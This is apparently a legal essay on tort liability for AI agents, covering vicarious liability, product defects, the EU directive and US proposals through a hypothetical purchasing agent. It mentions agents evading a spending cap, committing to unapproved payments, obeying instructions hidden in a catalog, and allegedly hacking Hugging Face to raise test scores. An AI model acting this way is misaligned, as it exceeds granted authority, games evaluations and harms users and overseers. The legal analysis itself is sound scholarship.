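The classic case on the scope of employment is *Joel v Morison* (1834). A horse-drawn cart knocked down a man in the City of London, and the cart's owner brought evidence that his servants normally had no reason to drive there. The judge, Baron Parke, told the jury that a master is liable if his servant goes out of his way while on the master's business, but not if the servant is on "a frolic of his own". The jury awarded the injured man £30. Lawyers still call a minor departure from the job a detour and a complete one a frolic. Under the *Restatement*, employees leave the scope of employment when they pursue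 an independent course of conduct that they don't intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

An employee can disobey an order and still be acting within the scope of the job. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had ordered its drivers not to obstruct other buses, but one driver pulled across the path of a rival's bus and caused an accident. The company was still liable because he was doing its work, however badly.

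If the purchasing agent were an employee, its $12,000 order would resemble the bus driver's maneuver. Ordering cleaning products was its job, and it placed the order for the hotel, so the hotel would be liable for the guest's burns even though the agent had exceeded its cap. Since the nineteenth century, an employer's liability has extended as far as the employee's job, which can go well beyond the employer's instructions. A liability rule that stopped at an agent's declared limits would be much narrower.

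As an example of a frolic, suppose the agent starts using the hotel's account to buy and resell industrial solvents, which has nothing to do with restocking, and a leaking drum burns a delivery driver. If an employee did this as a private venture, the hotel would not be vicariously liable, and the driver could sue the employee. If an AI agent does it, the hotel is not vicariously liable either, but the driver has nobody to sue in the employee's place. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who argues that agency stops being useful "at precisely the point where AI speed, autonomy, and opacity become most problematic".

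The driver could still try to prove that the hotel or the developer was negligent. In California, AB 316 might also stop the hotel from pleading a frolic, since that comes close to arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But he would lose the main advantage of vicarious liability, which is not having to prove that either company was careless.

Vicarious liability is hard to apply even when the agent acts within its assigned task, because it makes an employer pay for a wrong that the employee committed, and software can't commit a legal wrong. A court would have to ask whether a human buyer who ordered the acid cleaner would have been careless. German law would help the guest less in any case, because section 831 of the Civil Code lets employers escape liability by proving that they selected and supervised the employee carefully.

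### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a dispute over a few hundred dollars, decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already traveled. It also linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot".

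The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It also held that customers did not have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

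Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies are generally liable for what their employees tell customers in the course of their work. The ruling has limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "low-level" and its analysis rather superficial. The tribunal also didn't have to decide what happens when an agent goes outside its limits, because the chatbot gave a wrong answer on a subject it was there to discuss. It didn't have to divide the loss with a developer either, since the dispute was only between Moffatt and the airline.

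### Yao's three kinds of interaction

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) tries to fill the gap left by frolics by making the developer liable for them. It starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared activity, in which people act together when their plans fit together and each responds to the other. Yao argues that AI agents only imitate this, but well enough that users delegate to them as they would to a competent colleague. Courts should therefore, in Yao's view, look for the point where the agent departed from the plan the user had endorsed. Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction and matches each with existing law.

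- **Tool use.** A person controls every step, as with a search engine or a text editor. Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- **Collaborative planning.** A person may set the goal and leave the means to the AI. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, someone who promises a result and chooses their own methods, and whose client is generally not liable for those methods. The developer or deployer would be liable instead if it let the agent choose dangerous means. Alternatively, the AI may give advice that a person carries out, as when a lawyer files a brief with citations from a chatbot. Professionals must check such advice, but a developer that hid the AI's uncertainty may be liable for negligent misrepresentation.
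- **Autonomous drift.** The agent replaces the user's goal with another one. Yao treats this as a frolic, so the user's liability ends and the developer is strictly liable for designing an agent that could change course without checking with the user.

An incident can contain more than one kind of interaction, so Yao classifies the step that did the harm. A court would use the agent's activity log to answer four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions? Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance by being irreversible or legally consequential? The answer to the second question distinguishes collaboration from drift, so an agent that uses forbidden means to pursue the user's goal is still collaborating.

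In one of Yao's four cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman told the organizers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao classifies this as collaborative planning because sponsorship was a way into the forum, though not one Heyneman had approved. A general request for meetings shouldn't authorize a five-figure payment, so the developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable if the agent could make such a commitment without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to pay.

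The hotel's $12,000 order belongs in the same category. It served the goal of restocking, but the agent exceeded its permissions and nobody confirmed the purchase. Yao's approach would place most of the liability on the developer, which enforced the cap in only one tool. The employee analogy would make the hotel pay instead. Neither analogy clearly fits. The hotel let the agent work out how to buy things, as a contractor's client would, but it also supervised the agent's daily work and planned to check each order, which is more like what an employer does.

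Yao's category of drift may also cover less than it seems to, because an agent can do something outrageous while still pursuing its assigned goal. If OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to raise their test scores, as the nonprofit LASST alleges, the hacking was a means to their assigned goal and would probably not count as drift under Yao's questions.

When an agent really does drift, the law of frolics excuses the user but doesn't make the developer liable. Yao has to rely on product liability to make the developer pay, and the victim would need to show that the agent's design was defective.

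### Can the analogy survive without a person to deter?

Kolt uses agency law to understand the problems of delegating to AI and doesn't argue that courts should apply it directly. Some of the duties in agency law fit AI agents fairly well. Human representatives must interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes must ask for clarification. They can normally appoint helpers only with the principal's consent or in an emergency, which would be a useful rule for AI agents that create other agents.

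Kolt thinks the usual ways of enforcing such duties may fail. Human representatives care about pay, dismissal and damages, but AI agents don't by default value money or freedom. A developer could try to build in such interests, but an agent that cared about its own money would have the conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to control. Incentives also don't fix incompetence, which Kolt sees as the more common problem with AI agents. Agents are hard to supervise because they work so fast and on such a scale, and using other AI agents as monitors introduces the same weaknesses. Even switching an agent off may be costly for a business that depends on it.

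Kolt also cites Matthew Oliver, who has written on contracts made by AI. Oliver warns that companies might "avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate", because a principal's liability for a representative's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has. This is a serious problem for Yao's contractor analogy, because the less the hotel supervises its agent, the more the hotel looks like a contractor's client. Yao answers that a user who knowingly chooses an autonomous mode may bear a larger share of the fault. That helps, but it brings back the negligence questions the analogy was supposed to simplify.

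The lack of legal personality is a weaker objection. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that Roman law denied slaves legal personality but still held masters liable for their slaves' business dealings. A master was fully liable for a deal he had ordered. If the slave was managing a fund called a *peculium*, the master was liable for related deals up to the fund's value. Legislators could similarly make someone liable for what an AI agent does without declaring the agent a person.

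The objection about deterrence is only partly right. Employees rarely have enough money to pay for a serious injury, so vicarious liability has always worked mainly by pressuring employers, who choose, train and supervise their staff and can buy insurance. This reasoning also applies to AI agents, arguably more strongly, since a developer can correct a fault in every copy of an agent at once. The frolic exception is harder to justify. It excuses employers because the employee was acting on their own account and is personally liable, but an AI agent does not act on its own account. A court that borrows vicarious liability for AI agents should therefore drop the exception or make someone else pay.

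That leaves open whether the developer or the user is the "employer". Kolt would look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Principals are also liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising a representative, and Kolt suggests adapting this rule to cover the companies that design and deploy AI agents.

Courts have also applied a control test to borrowed employees. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbor board had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver carelessly injured someone. The House of Lords held the board liable because the stevedores could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. It did so despite a clause in the hire contract that made him the stevedores' servant. A developer is in a similar position to the board when the hotel decides what to buy and the developer's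 training and software determine how the agent buys it. A clause making the user "solely responsible" should matter just as little to an injured guest. Unlike the stevedores, though, the hotel can change how the agent works by switching off reviews and raising the cap. If one of those changes caused the burn, the hotel also controlled part of how the agent made the purchase.

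## When is an agent a defective product?

Product liability concerns the safety of the agent itself. In principle, the burned guest could sue the developer without proving that anyone there was careless. She would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her burn.

In the United States she might first have to show that an agent is a product, because courts developed these rules for physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia lost their claim because the court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. An agent that orders acid does more than supply information, and at least one judge has accepted a similar distinction. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim over a chatbot proceed to the extent that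 it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its output.

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) divides defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care. An agent would have such a defect if a failed update left the spending cap out of one hotel's copy.

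These cases will be rare because copies of software are nearly always identical. As Herbosch points out, most harmful AI outputs come from training, so courts usually treat them as design problems. The guest could argue that the developer intended the agent to obey its $5,000 cap, so an agent that got around the cap departed from its design. If a court accepted this argument, the developer would be strictly liable whenever an agent broke its declared limits. But a court would probably answer that every copy had the same tendency to look for a way around the cap, so the tendency is part of the design.

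A design defect affects every copy. The purchasing agent's design might be defective because it has no hazard check, or because the cap applies only in the ordering tool.

A product has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the risk. A warning such as "The agent confuses products with similar names, so check the concentration of any chemical" would direct a reviewer to the right line on the screen, while "The agent may make mistakes" doesn't help much. Herbosch thinks warnings are of limited use for complex systems because developers struggle to convey the risks fully.

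### Two tests for a defective design

The consumer expectation test treats a product as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Its American version comes from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), which made sellers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products. A comment on that section defines such a product as one that is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer with ordinary knowledge would expect.

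Under the risk-utility test, adopted in Section 2 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost. The test closely resembles Judge Hand's formula for negligence, but it concerns whether the product should have been different rather than whether the company behaved reasonably.

California lets claimants win under either test, a rule set in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). In that case, falling lumber injured an inexperienced operator who was using a high-lift loader on sloping ground. The trial judge had told the jury to consider whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its "intended use". The California Supreme Court held that this was wrong, partly because a product must also be safe for uses the maker can reasonably foresee. It also held that, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury,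 the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, the claimant instead has to prove that a better design was available, which is much harder for someone who has never seen the agent's code.

*Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limited the consumer expectation test to cases where jurors know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. A Camaro's wheel had broken loose in a collision and pushed the floor into the driver's ankles. Drivers know that a car shouldn't explode at a stoplight, but they don't know how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular collision, so jurors need experts and the risk-utility test to decide that.

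Suppose the purchasing agent confuses two product names and orders the acid. The guest would argue that nobody expects a request for mild cleaner to lead to an order for industrial acid. The developer would reply that how a model matches words to products is as technical as a wheel assembly. The judge's choice between these arguments could decide the case. The table below uses the invented figures from the negligence example, in which the hazard check is worth its cost if customers skip half the reviews but not if they review every order.

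| Circumstances of the mix-up | Consumer expectation test | Risk-utility test |
|---|---|---|
| Customers review every order | Probably defective | Not defective, because the check costs more than it saves |
| Customers skip half the reviews | Probably defective | Defective |
| Customers skip half the reviews, and everyone knows that agents often mix up products | Probably not defective | Defective |

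Under the American consumer expectation test, a developer could benefit from its industry's bad reputation, as the last row shows. The risk-utility test avoids this problem, but the guest gets nothing under it when no affordable fix exists.

If someone had hidden instructions in the supplier's catalog, a court would probably use the risk-utility test. Most people don't know how well an agent should resist such an attack, so the guest would need an expert to show that a better defense was available at a reasonable cost.

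### When the manual and the marketing disagree

A developer's manual often declares narrower limits than its advertising. In some leading American cases, the broader message has counted for a great deal.

In *Leichtamer v. American Motors* (1981), a Jeep flipped end over end on a steep off-road hill, killing two people and injuring two others. The company's television advertisements had shown Jeeps driving up and down steep hills. The Ohio Supreme Court held that advertising was highly relevant to how safe consumers expect a product to be.

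*Denny v. Ford* (1995) is even closer to the problem with agents. Nancy Denny braked hard to avoid a deer, and her Ford Bronco II rolled over. Ford argued that the vehicle's high, narrow design was useful for driving off-road, but its marketing manual had recommended presenting the Bronco II as suitable for commuting and city driving. The jury found that the design was not defective under the risk-utility test, but that the vehicle was not reasonably safe for the ordinary purposes for which Ford had sold it. New York's highest court let both findings stand because the second depended on consumer expectations, so a design that was justified for off-road driving could still be unsafe for the everyday driving Ford had promoted.

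Suppose the purchasing agent's manual requires staff to review every order, but the developer advertises that the agent "restocks your business while you sleep". If staff review the orders, the agent passes the risk-utility test because the hazard check would cost more than it saves. But the advertisement encourages customers to skip the reviews, so a jury could find the agent unsafe for the use the developer advertised. Anthropic's conflicting descriptions of Claude in Chrome raise a similar problem. In 2025, a Florida jury considered a comparable mismatch when it found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system.

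A manual can still help the developer. A limit stated clearly on the screen where the hotel switches off reviews is much better evidence of what buyers expect than a help page few of them open. Courts may also expect a hotel company to read the documentation more carefully than a consumer would. But the guest has read neither the manual nor the advertisement. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court extended strict product liability to bystanders, reasoning that they need at least as much protection as buyers because they can't inspect the product.

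If the hotel itself sues over a bad purchase, contract law may also favor the broader statement. The Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of goods in nearly every state, and courts often apply it to software. Under the Code, a seller's description can become a warranty, and a disclaimer has no effect if a court can't reasonably reconcile the two. The disclaimer "for entertainment purposes only" would be hard to reconcile with a promise that an assistant can do the shopping.

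### When a warning does not excuse the design

The hotel that switched off reviews ignored a declared limit, which might have ended the claim against the developer under a comment on section 402A. The comment let sellers assume that people would read and follow a warning, and a product that was safe when the warning was followed was not defective. The *Restatement (Third)* rejects this approach. A maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place.

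In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic tried to mount a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim, and it exploded. A label on the tire warned against this and pictured a worker being thrown into the air. Despite the warning, the Texas Supreme Court upheld his compensation because a safer design was available, with a stronger edge that competitors already used.

For the purchasing agent, a safer design might lock reviews on for chemicals but let customers switch them off for towels. If no customer would otherwise have reviewed anything, reviewing all chemical orders would cost 5,000 customers $60 each a year, or $300,000 in total. It would prevent four of the six yearly burns, avoiding $600,000 in harm. Unless the lock would be expensive to build or cause serious delays, leaving it out could be a design defect even if the manual clearly told customers to keep reviews on.

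The developer doesn't have to design against every misuse. It probably couldn't foresee a customer rewriting the software to remove a fixed cap, or connecting a purchasing agent to a swimming pool's chlorine pump. But what a developer can foresee changes as it learns how people use the product. If it knows from its records that half its customers skip reviews, it can hardly claim that skipping them is unforeseeable.

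### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

Developers often defend themselves by arguing that users know AI makes mistakes. A German court rejected a version of this argument in 2026, although not in a product liability case.

Google places AI-written summaries above its search results. In January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publisher with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summary began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions, among other things. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it cited, a warning from a law firm, didn't mention the publisher.

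On May 28, Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that people are responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it. The summary read as a complete answer and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

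This last argument also applies to AI agents, which developers sell mainly as a way to save work. A developer can't easily promise to save customers the work and then rely on them to redo it. The argument is weaker if customers can check the agent's work quickly. If the hotel needs only five minutes to review a chemical order, it still gets most of the benefit of the agent.

The ruling is only a modest precedent for the guest. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) notes that it granted an interim injunction. It also protected a company's reputation. Google plans to appeal, according to Security Management. The court also relied on the lack of any hint of unreliability, so a prominent warning might have helped Google somewhat.

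German courts still give some weight to user caution. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) compares the Munich ruling with one from Berlin four days later, in which a perfume company objected to AI summaries that pointed users to cheaper imitations. The Berlin court assumed that a reasonably observant user would recognize the summaries as information from other websites, and found that Google had not used the company's trademarks. The Berlin summaries stayed close to the search results, while the Munich summary made new claims. A purchasing agent goes further than both kinds of summary because it acts on its own conclusions.

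### The EU's new test for defects

A new EU directive on product liability applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The directive replaces one from 1985 that didn't mention software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. It excludes mere information and free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially.

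A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is a consumer expectation test, but it concerns what the public at large is *entitled* to expect. Agents' reputation for mixing up products would therefore be a weaker defense than in the United States. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

- the product's presentation, design and instructions;
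- its reasonably foreseeable use;
- its ability to keep learning or acquire new features;
- the foreseeable effects of other products used with it;
- safety and cybersecurity requirements;
- the needs of the people it is meant for.

The directive gives declared limits a modest role. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Under the directive's recitals, the introductory passages that guide interpretation, foreseeable use includes the use described in the manufacturer's information, but also the ordinary use suggested by the product's design and any use that could result from lawful and readily predictable human behavior. A switch for turning off reviews suggests that customers may turn them off. Foreseeable misuse includes lapses of concentration, such as a reviewer overlooking a figure on the screen.

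The recitals also cover an agent that gets around its cap, because they hold a manufacturer liable when its product develops unexpected behavior that causes harm. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that even the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defense for some products. A developer would struggle to prove this about an agent that works around an obstacle, because the industry has already documented such behavior. A developer also generally cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if it came from software or updates still under the developer's control.

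### Evidence and other people's fault

The guest still has to prove defect, damage and causation, but the directive makes this easier. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The developer may have to compile new documents and explain technical material clearly. The court can protect the developer's trade secrets.

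The court presumes that the agent was defective if the developer fails to disclose what it should, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the agent obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. Another presumption seems designed for AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the guest only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the burn, is likely, without explaining how the AI works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with logs showing that the hotel asked for acid.

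The directive also limits the developer's ability to blame others. A court can reduce or eliminate the award because of the injured person's fault, but not because of a third party's. The hotel is a third party to the guest's claim against the developer, so if the agent was defective, the developer owes her full compensation even if the hotel carelessly switched off reviews. The developer must then try to recover part of it from the hotel under national law. When an outsider plants instructions in a catalog, that crime might break the chain of causation in a negligence case, but under the directive it doesn't reduce the developer's liability if the agent's vulnerability made it defective.

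If a defect in the model made the agent defective, the guest can claim the full amount from either the company that built the model or the separate company that built the agent. The model's builder is not liable if it proves that the agent's design, or the instructions of the agent's builder, caused the defect. A business becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service or on the market. Using a switch the developer provided probably doesn't make a business a manufacturer, because the developer has authorized that change. No contract can limit what any of these companies owes the guest.

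### Which losses the directive covers

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. Most of the mistakes a shopping or office agent is likely to make don't cause those kinds of damage.

| Harm from a defective agent | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A guest's burns | Yes | Personal injury, which includes medically recognized psychological harm |
| Family photos deleted without a backup | Yes | Loss of data not used for work |
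| A freelancer's client files deleted | No | Data used for work |
| Acid damage to the hotel's floor | No | A company's business property |
| A shopper's money spent on the wrong item | No | Purely financial loss |

Discrimination and breaches of privacy also don't by themselves trigger liability under the directive. Victims may have claims under other laws, but the directive's presumptions won't apply to those claims.

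### Old agents and late legislatures

Agents already on the EU market by the deadline stay under the old rules until someone substantially modifies them. Replacing the underlying model could count as a substantial modification. If no other safety rule sets the threshold, an update counts only if it changes the agent's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. An update that only makes the agent safer doesn't count.

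Each member state has to write the directive into national law. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The German rules cover apps, other software and AI systems from December 9, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on December 4, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. A person injured in Austria generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. Until Austria passes its own law, courts there can only interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive, as far as that law's wording allows.

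The United Kingdom is outside the EU and still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which uses a similar expectation test but doesn't mention software.

### Two American proposals

The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a Senate bill summarized by Durbin and Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim for AI. Developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. Deployers, which under the bill include businesses that use an agent for themselves, would be treated as developers if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended use.

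Declared limits could matter more under the bill than under the EU directive. If the manual requires human review, a hotel that deliberately switches reviews off may be misusing the agent contrary to its intended use, even though using a built-in switch probably isn't a substantial modification. A careless reviewer would not make the hotel liable under the bill. The court would dismiss the hotel from the case if the developer was a party, subject to its jurisdiction and solvent. If the developer couldn't be held to account, the hotel would be liable in its place and could then seek reimbursement. This protects the guest when the developer is bankrupt or foreign, but it could leave a small hotel with a liability it didn't expect.

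The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waived rights or unreasonably limited liability, even between a developer and a business customer. A clause making the hotel "solely responsible" might therefore not protect the developer from claims by the hotel or the guest. The bill would override state law only where the two conflicted, and states could provide stronger protection.

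The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, offers model legislation for states in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). The bill would treat frontier models as products under existing state law, which would remove the uncertainty left by cases like *Winter*. It covers general-purpose models that are trained with 10²⁶ computing operations and could cause death, serious injury or disruption to critical infrastructure if left uncontrolled. It exempts single-task tools, so it might cover the model inside a purchasing agent but not the agent itself.

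Under the model bill, the frontier developer remains the manufacturer unless someone else "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model. A developer that expects customers to loosen its safeguards is therefore still the manufacturer when they do. The bill would void contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability to other businesses, and would bar the defense that a model acted on its own, much as California's AB 316 does.

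Courts would judge whether a model is defective partly by its human control mechanisms, its safety and security protocols, and how rigorously the developer tested it before release. These factors would give courts something concrete to examine, but testing and protocols largely concern the developer's conduct. Relying on them would make product liability more like negligence, and might help a developer that tested thoroughly but still released a dangerous agent.

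### Are agents ordinary products?

Both proposals assume that product liability suits AI agents. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) defends that assumption against scholars who want a new legal regime. Like makers of ordinary products, developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, because they choose the training data, design and safeguards, and they can also spread the cost through their prices.

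Herbosch thinks users should sometimes share responsibility with developers, as when a doctor knows an AI tool's error rate and still treats a patient solely on its advice. If developers bore all the responsibility, users would have little reason to be careful, and developers might withhold imperfect but useful tools. He thinks users' responsibility should depend on how well they can understand the risk. On that view, the hotel should be responsible for skipping reviews of chemicals, but not for failing to detect a hidden instruction.

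Critics object that agents are too unpredictable for this comparison. A vending machine follows fixed rules, while even a spam filter learns its rules from examples. If nobody programmed or foresaw the harmful step, it is hard to trace the harm to a human choice.

Herbosch replies that tort law already deals with this kind of uncertainty in medicine. When a doctor fails to give a treatment that works only sometimes, nobody can know whether it would have saved the patient, so some courts award damages for the lost chance. Suppose better training would have prevented 30 percent of the agent's dangerous mix-ups. Under the usual rule, the guest would recover nothing, because her burn would probably have happened anyway. Under the lost-chance rule, she would receive 30 percent of $150,000, or $45,000. Some courts reject this approach even in medicine, as the House of Lords did in *Gregg v Scott*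 (2005).

The reply works fairly well for causation but less well for defectiveness. It is hard to show that different training would have made an agent safer overall, because training that removes one mistake may introduce others. Herbosch accepts that the usual categories fit AI badly, and suggests treating inadequate training data like a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable for it. But a court would still have to decide when data is "inadequate". It could hardly do so without asking what better data was reasonably available, which is close to the risk-utility question he wants to avoid.

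Herbosch also limits his argument to existing and foreseeable systems, which he describes as suited to specific tasks. The agents that left OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face don't fit that description well. He accepts that the law may have to focus more on agents' own behavior as they become more capable. But OpenAI controlled these agents' training, safeguards and test environment, so his main reason for holding developers responsible still applies.

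## What would strict liability change?

Even if every customer reviews the purchasing agent's orders, negligence and the risk-utility test can leave two burned guests a year without compensation. Strict liability would make someone compensate them, but lawyers use the term for at least three different rules, and whether the developer or the hotel pays depends on which rule applies.

### Three rules with the same name

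**Abnormally dangerous activities.** In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir broke through disused shafts and flooded a neighbor's coal mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable although he had not been careless. American courts apply a similar rule to activities such as blasting, and hold whoever carries on the activity liable. Under the *Restatement* volume on physical harm (2010), the rule covers activities that are not in common use and that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

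A purchasing agent would probably fail both conditions, since it causes at most one burn in a million orders and office agents are already common. Courts are also reluctant to extend the rule. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, because ordinary care would have prevented the leak and negligence law could deal with it. Training or releasing the most capable models is a better candidate for strict liability, because few companies do it and nobody knows how to make such models reliably safe. Declared limits would hardly matter in that case, since the rule depends on how dangerous the activity is.

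Strict liability can apply to whoever keeps or operates a dangerous thing. Someone who keeps a tiger pays if it mauls a visitor, however strong the cage was. German law makes the keeper of a car strictly liable for most injuries it causes, and section 833 of the Civil Code has a similar rule for animals. For a working animal, such as a farm dog, the keeper can escape liability by proving reasonable care. The hotel would be the purchasing agent's keeper because it runs the agent and benefits from it. The developer's declared limits wouldn't affect the guest's claim, but they could affect whether the hotel gets its money back from the developer.

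Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* objects to this rule by questioning whether users should bear all these risks when they include small businesses with little or no technical expertise. The usual reply is that the guest knows which hotel she stayed in, and that the hotel can insure itself and decides which jobs to give the agent. This reply is reasonable for a hotel chain but weaker for a family guesthouse that can't negotiate with the developer.

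Strict liability could make a maker pay for all the harm its product causes, even if the product isn't defective. Courts have rarely imposed liability this broad. In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985), Maryland's highest court held that makers of cheap, easily hidden handguns could be strictly liable to people shot with them in crimes, even though the guns worked as designed. The state legislature overturned the ruling three years later.

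Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm its agent causes, and the limits it declared matter only if the legislature writes them into the law. Deciding what the agent "caused" is hard. If a hotel asks the agent to buy industrial acid to clean a drain, and someone is burned when a cleaner uses it on a bathroom floor instead, the agent's purchase contributed to the injury but the agent did nothing wrong. A sensible statute would exclude such cases, perhaps by covering only acts that would be wrongful if a person did them.

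| Rule | Who pays the guest | Do declared limits matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Whoever carries on the activity, probably the developer if the activity is releasing a model | Hardly |
| Keeper or operator liability | The hotel | Only between the hotel and the developer |
| Liability for everything a product does | The developer | Only if the statute makes them matter |

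### How much to use an agent

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that liability gives companies a financial reason to find risks, test for them and build protections before release. Negligence liability already does this to some extent. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that strict liability also affects how much of an activity people undertake. For example, a careful driver who causes an accident pays nothing under negligence, so she has no legal reason to drive less. Under strict liability she pays for every accident she causes, so she would skip trips that aren't worth the risk.

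The same applies to the purchasing agent. The 5,000 businesses in the running example place 120,000 chemical orders a year. With reviews, these orders cause two burns costing $150,000 each, an average of $2.50 per order. Suppose that human buyers never make this mistake, and that using the agent instead saves $4 on half of these orders and $1 on the other half, after the cost of the review.

Under negligence, hotels that review their orders don't pay for the burns that still happen, so they use the agent for all 120,000 orders. If the developer is strictly liable and adds $2.50 to the price of each chemical order, hotels use the agent only for orders where it saves them $4.

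| Rule | Chemical orders by agent | Savings before burns | Cost of burns | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 120,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability | 60,000 | $240,000 | $150,000 | $90,000 |

In this example, strict liability improves outcomes only because hotels use the agent less. A developer that pays for every burn would still leave out the hazard check, because the check costs $300,000 a year and would prevent at most $200,000 in harm from burns.

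That improvement depends on how the developer charges. If it adds a flat $60 a year to each subscription instead, it collects the same $300,000, but subscribed hotels still pay nothing extra for each order. Some hotels might cancel, and the others would go on ordering chemicals as before. Making the hotel strictly liable would avoid this problem, because the hotel chooses which orders to give the agent.

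Developer liability could also make users less careful. If guests always collect from the developer, the hotel has less reason to spend $60 a year reviewing its chemical orders. Adding the negligence shield that Pearson proposes would remove that reason entirely. The law could instead leave the hotel liable for its own negligence and let the developer recover part of the award from it. The two companies would then have some of the arguments about fault that strict liability was supposed to avoid, but they would have them after the guest had been paid.

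### Does strict liability slow innovation?

Strict liability would probably slow some product releases, and the benefit in the table above comes from that slowdown. A developer still wouldn't need anyone's permission to release a product, so it could go ahead whenever it expected to earn more than the harm would cost.

The stronger version of the objection is that strict liability could stop worthwhile projects, because developers would pay all the costs of what they build but receive only a fraction of the benefits. If a research agent helps discover a drug, for example, patients gain much more than the developer earns. A subsidy could correct this, but legislatures would have to fund it. The problem seems small for purchasing agents, because their benefits go mostly to customers who pay for them.

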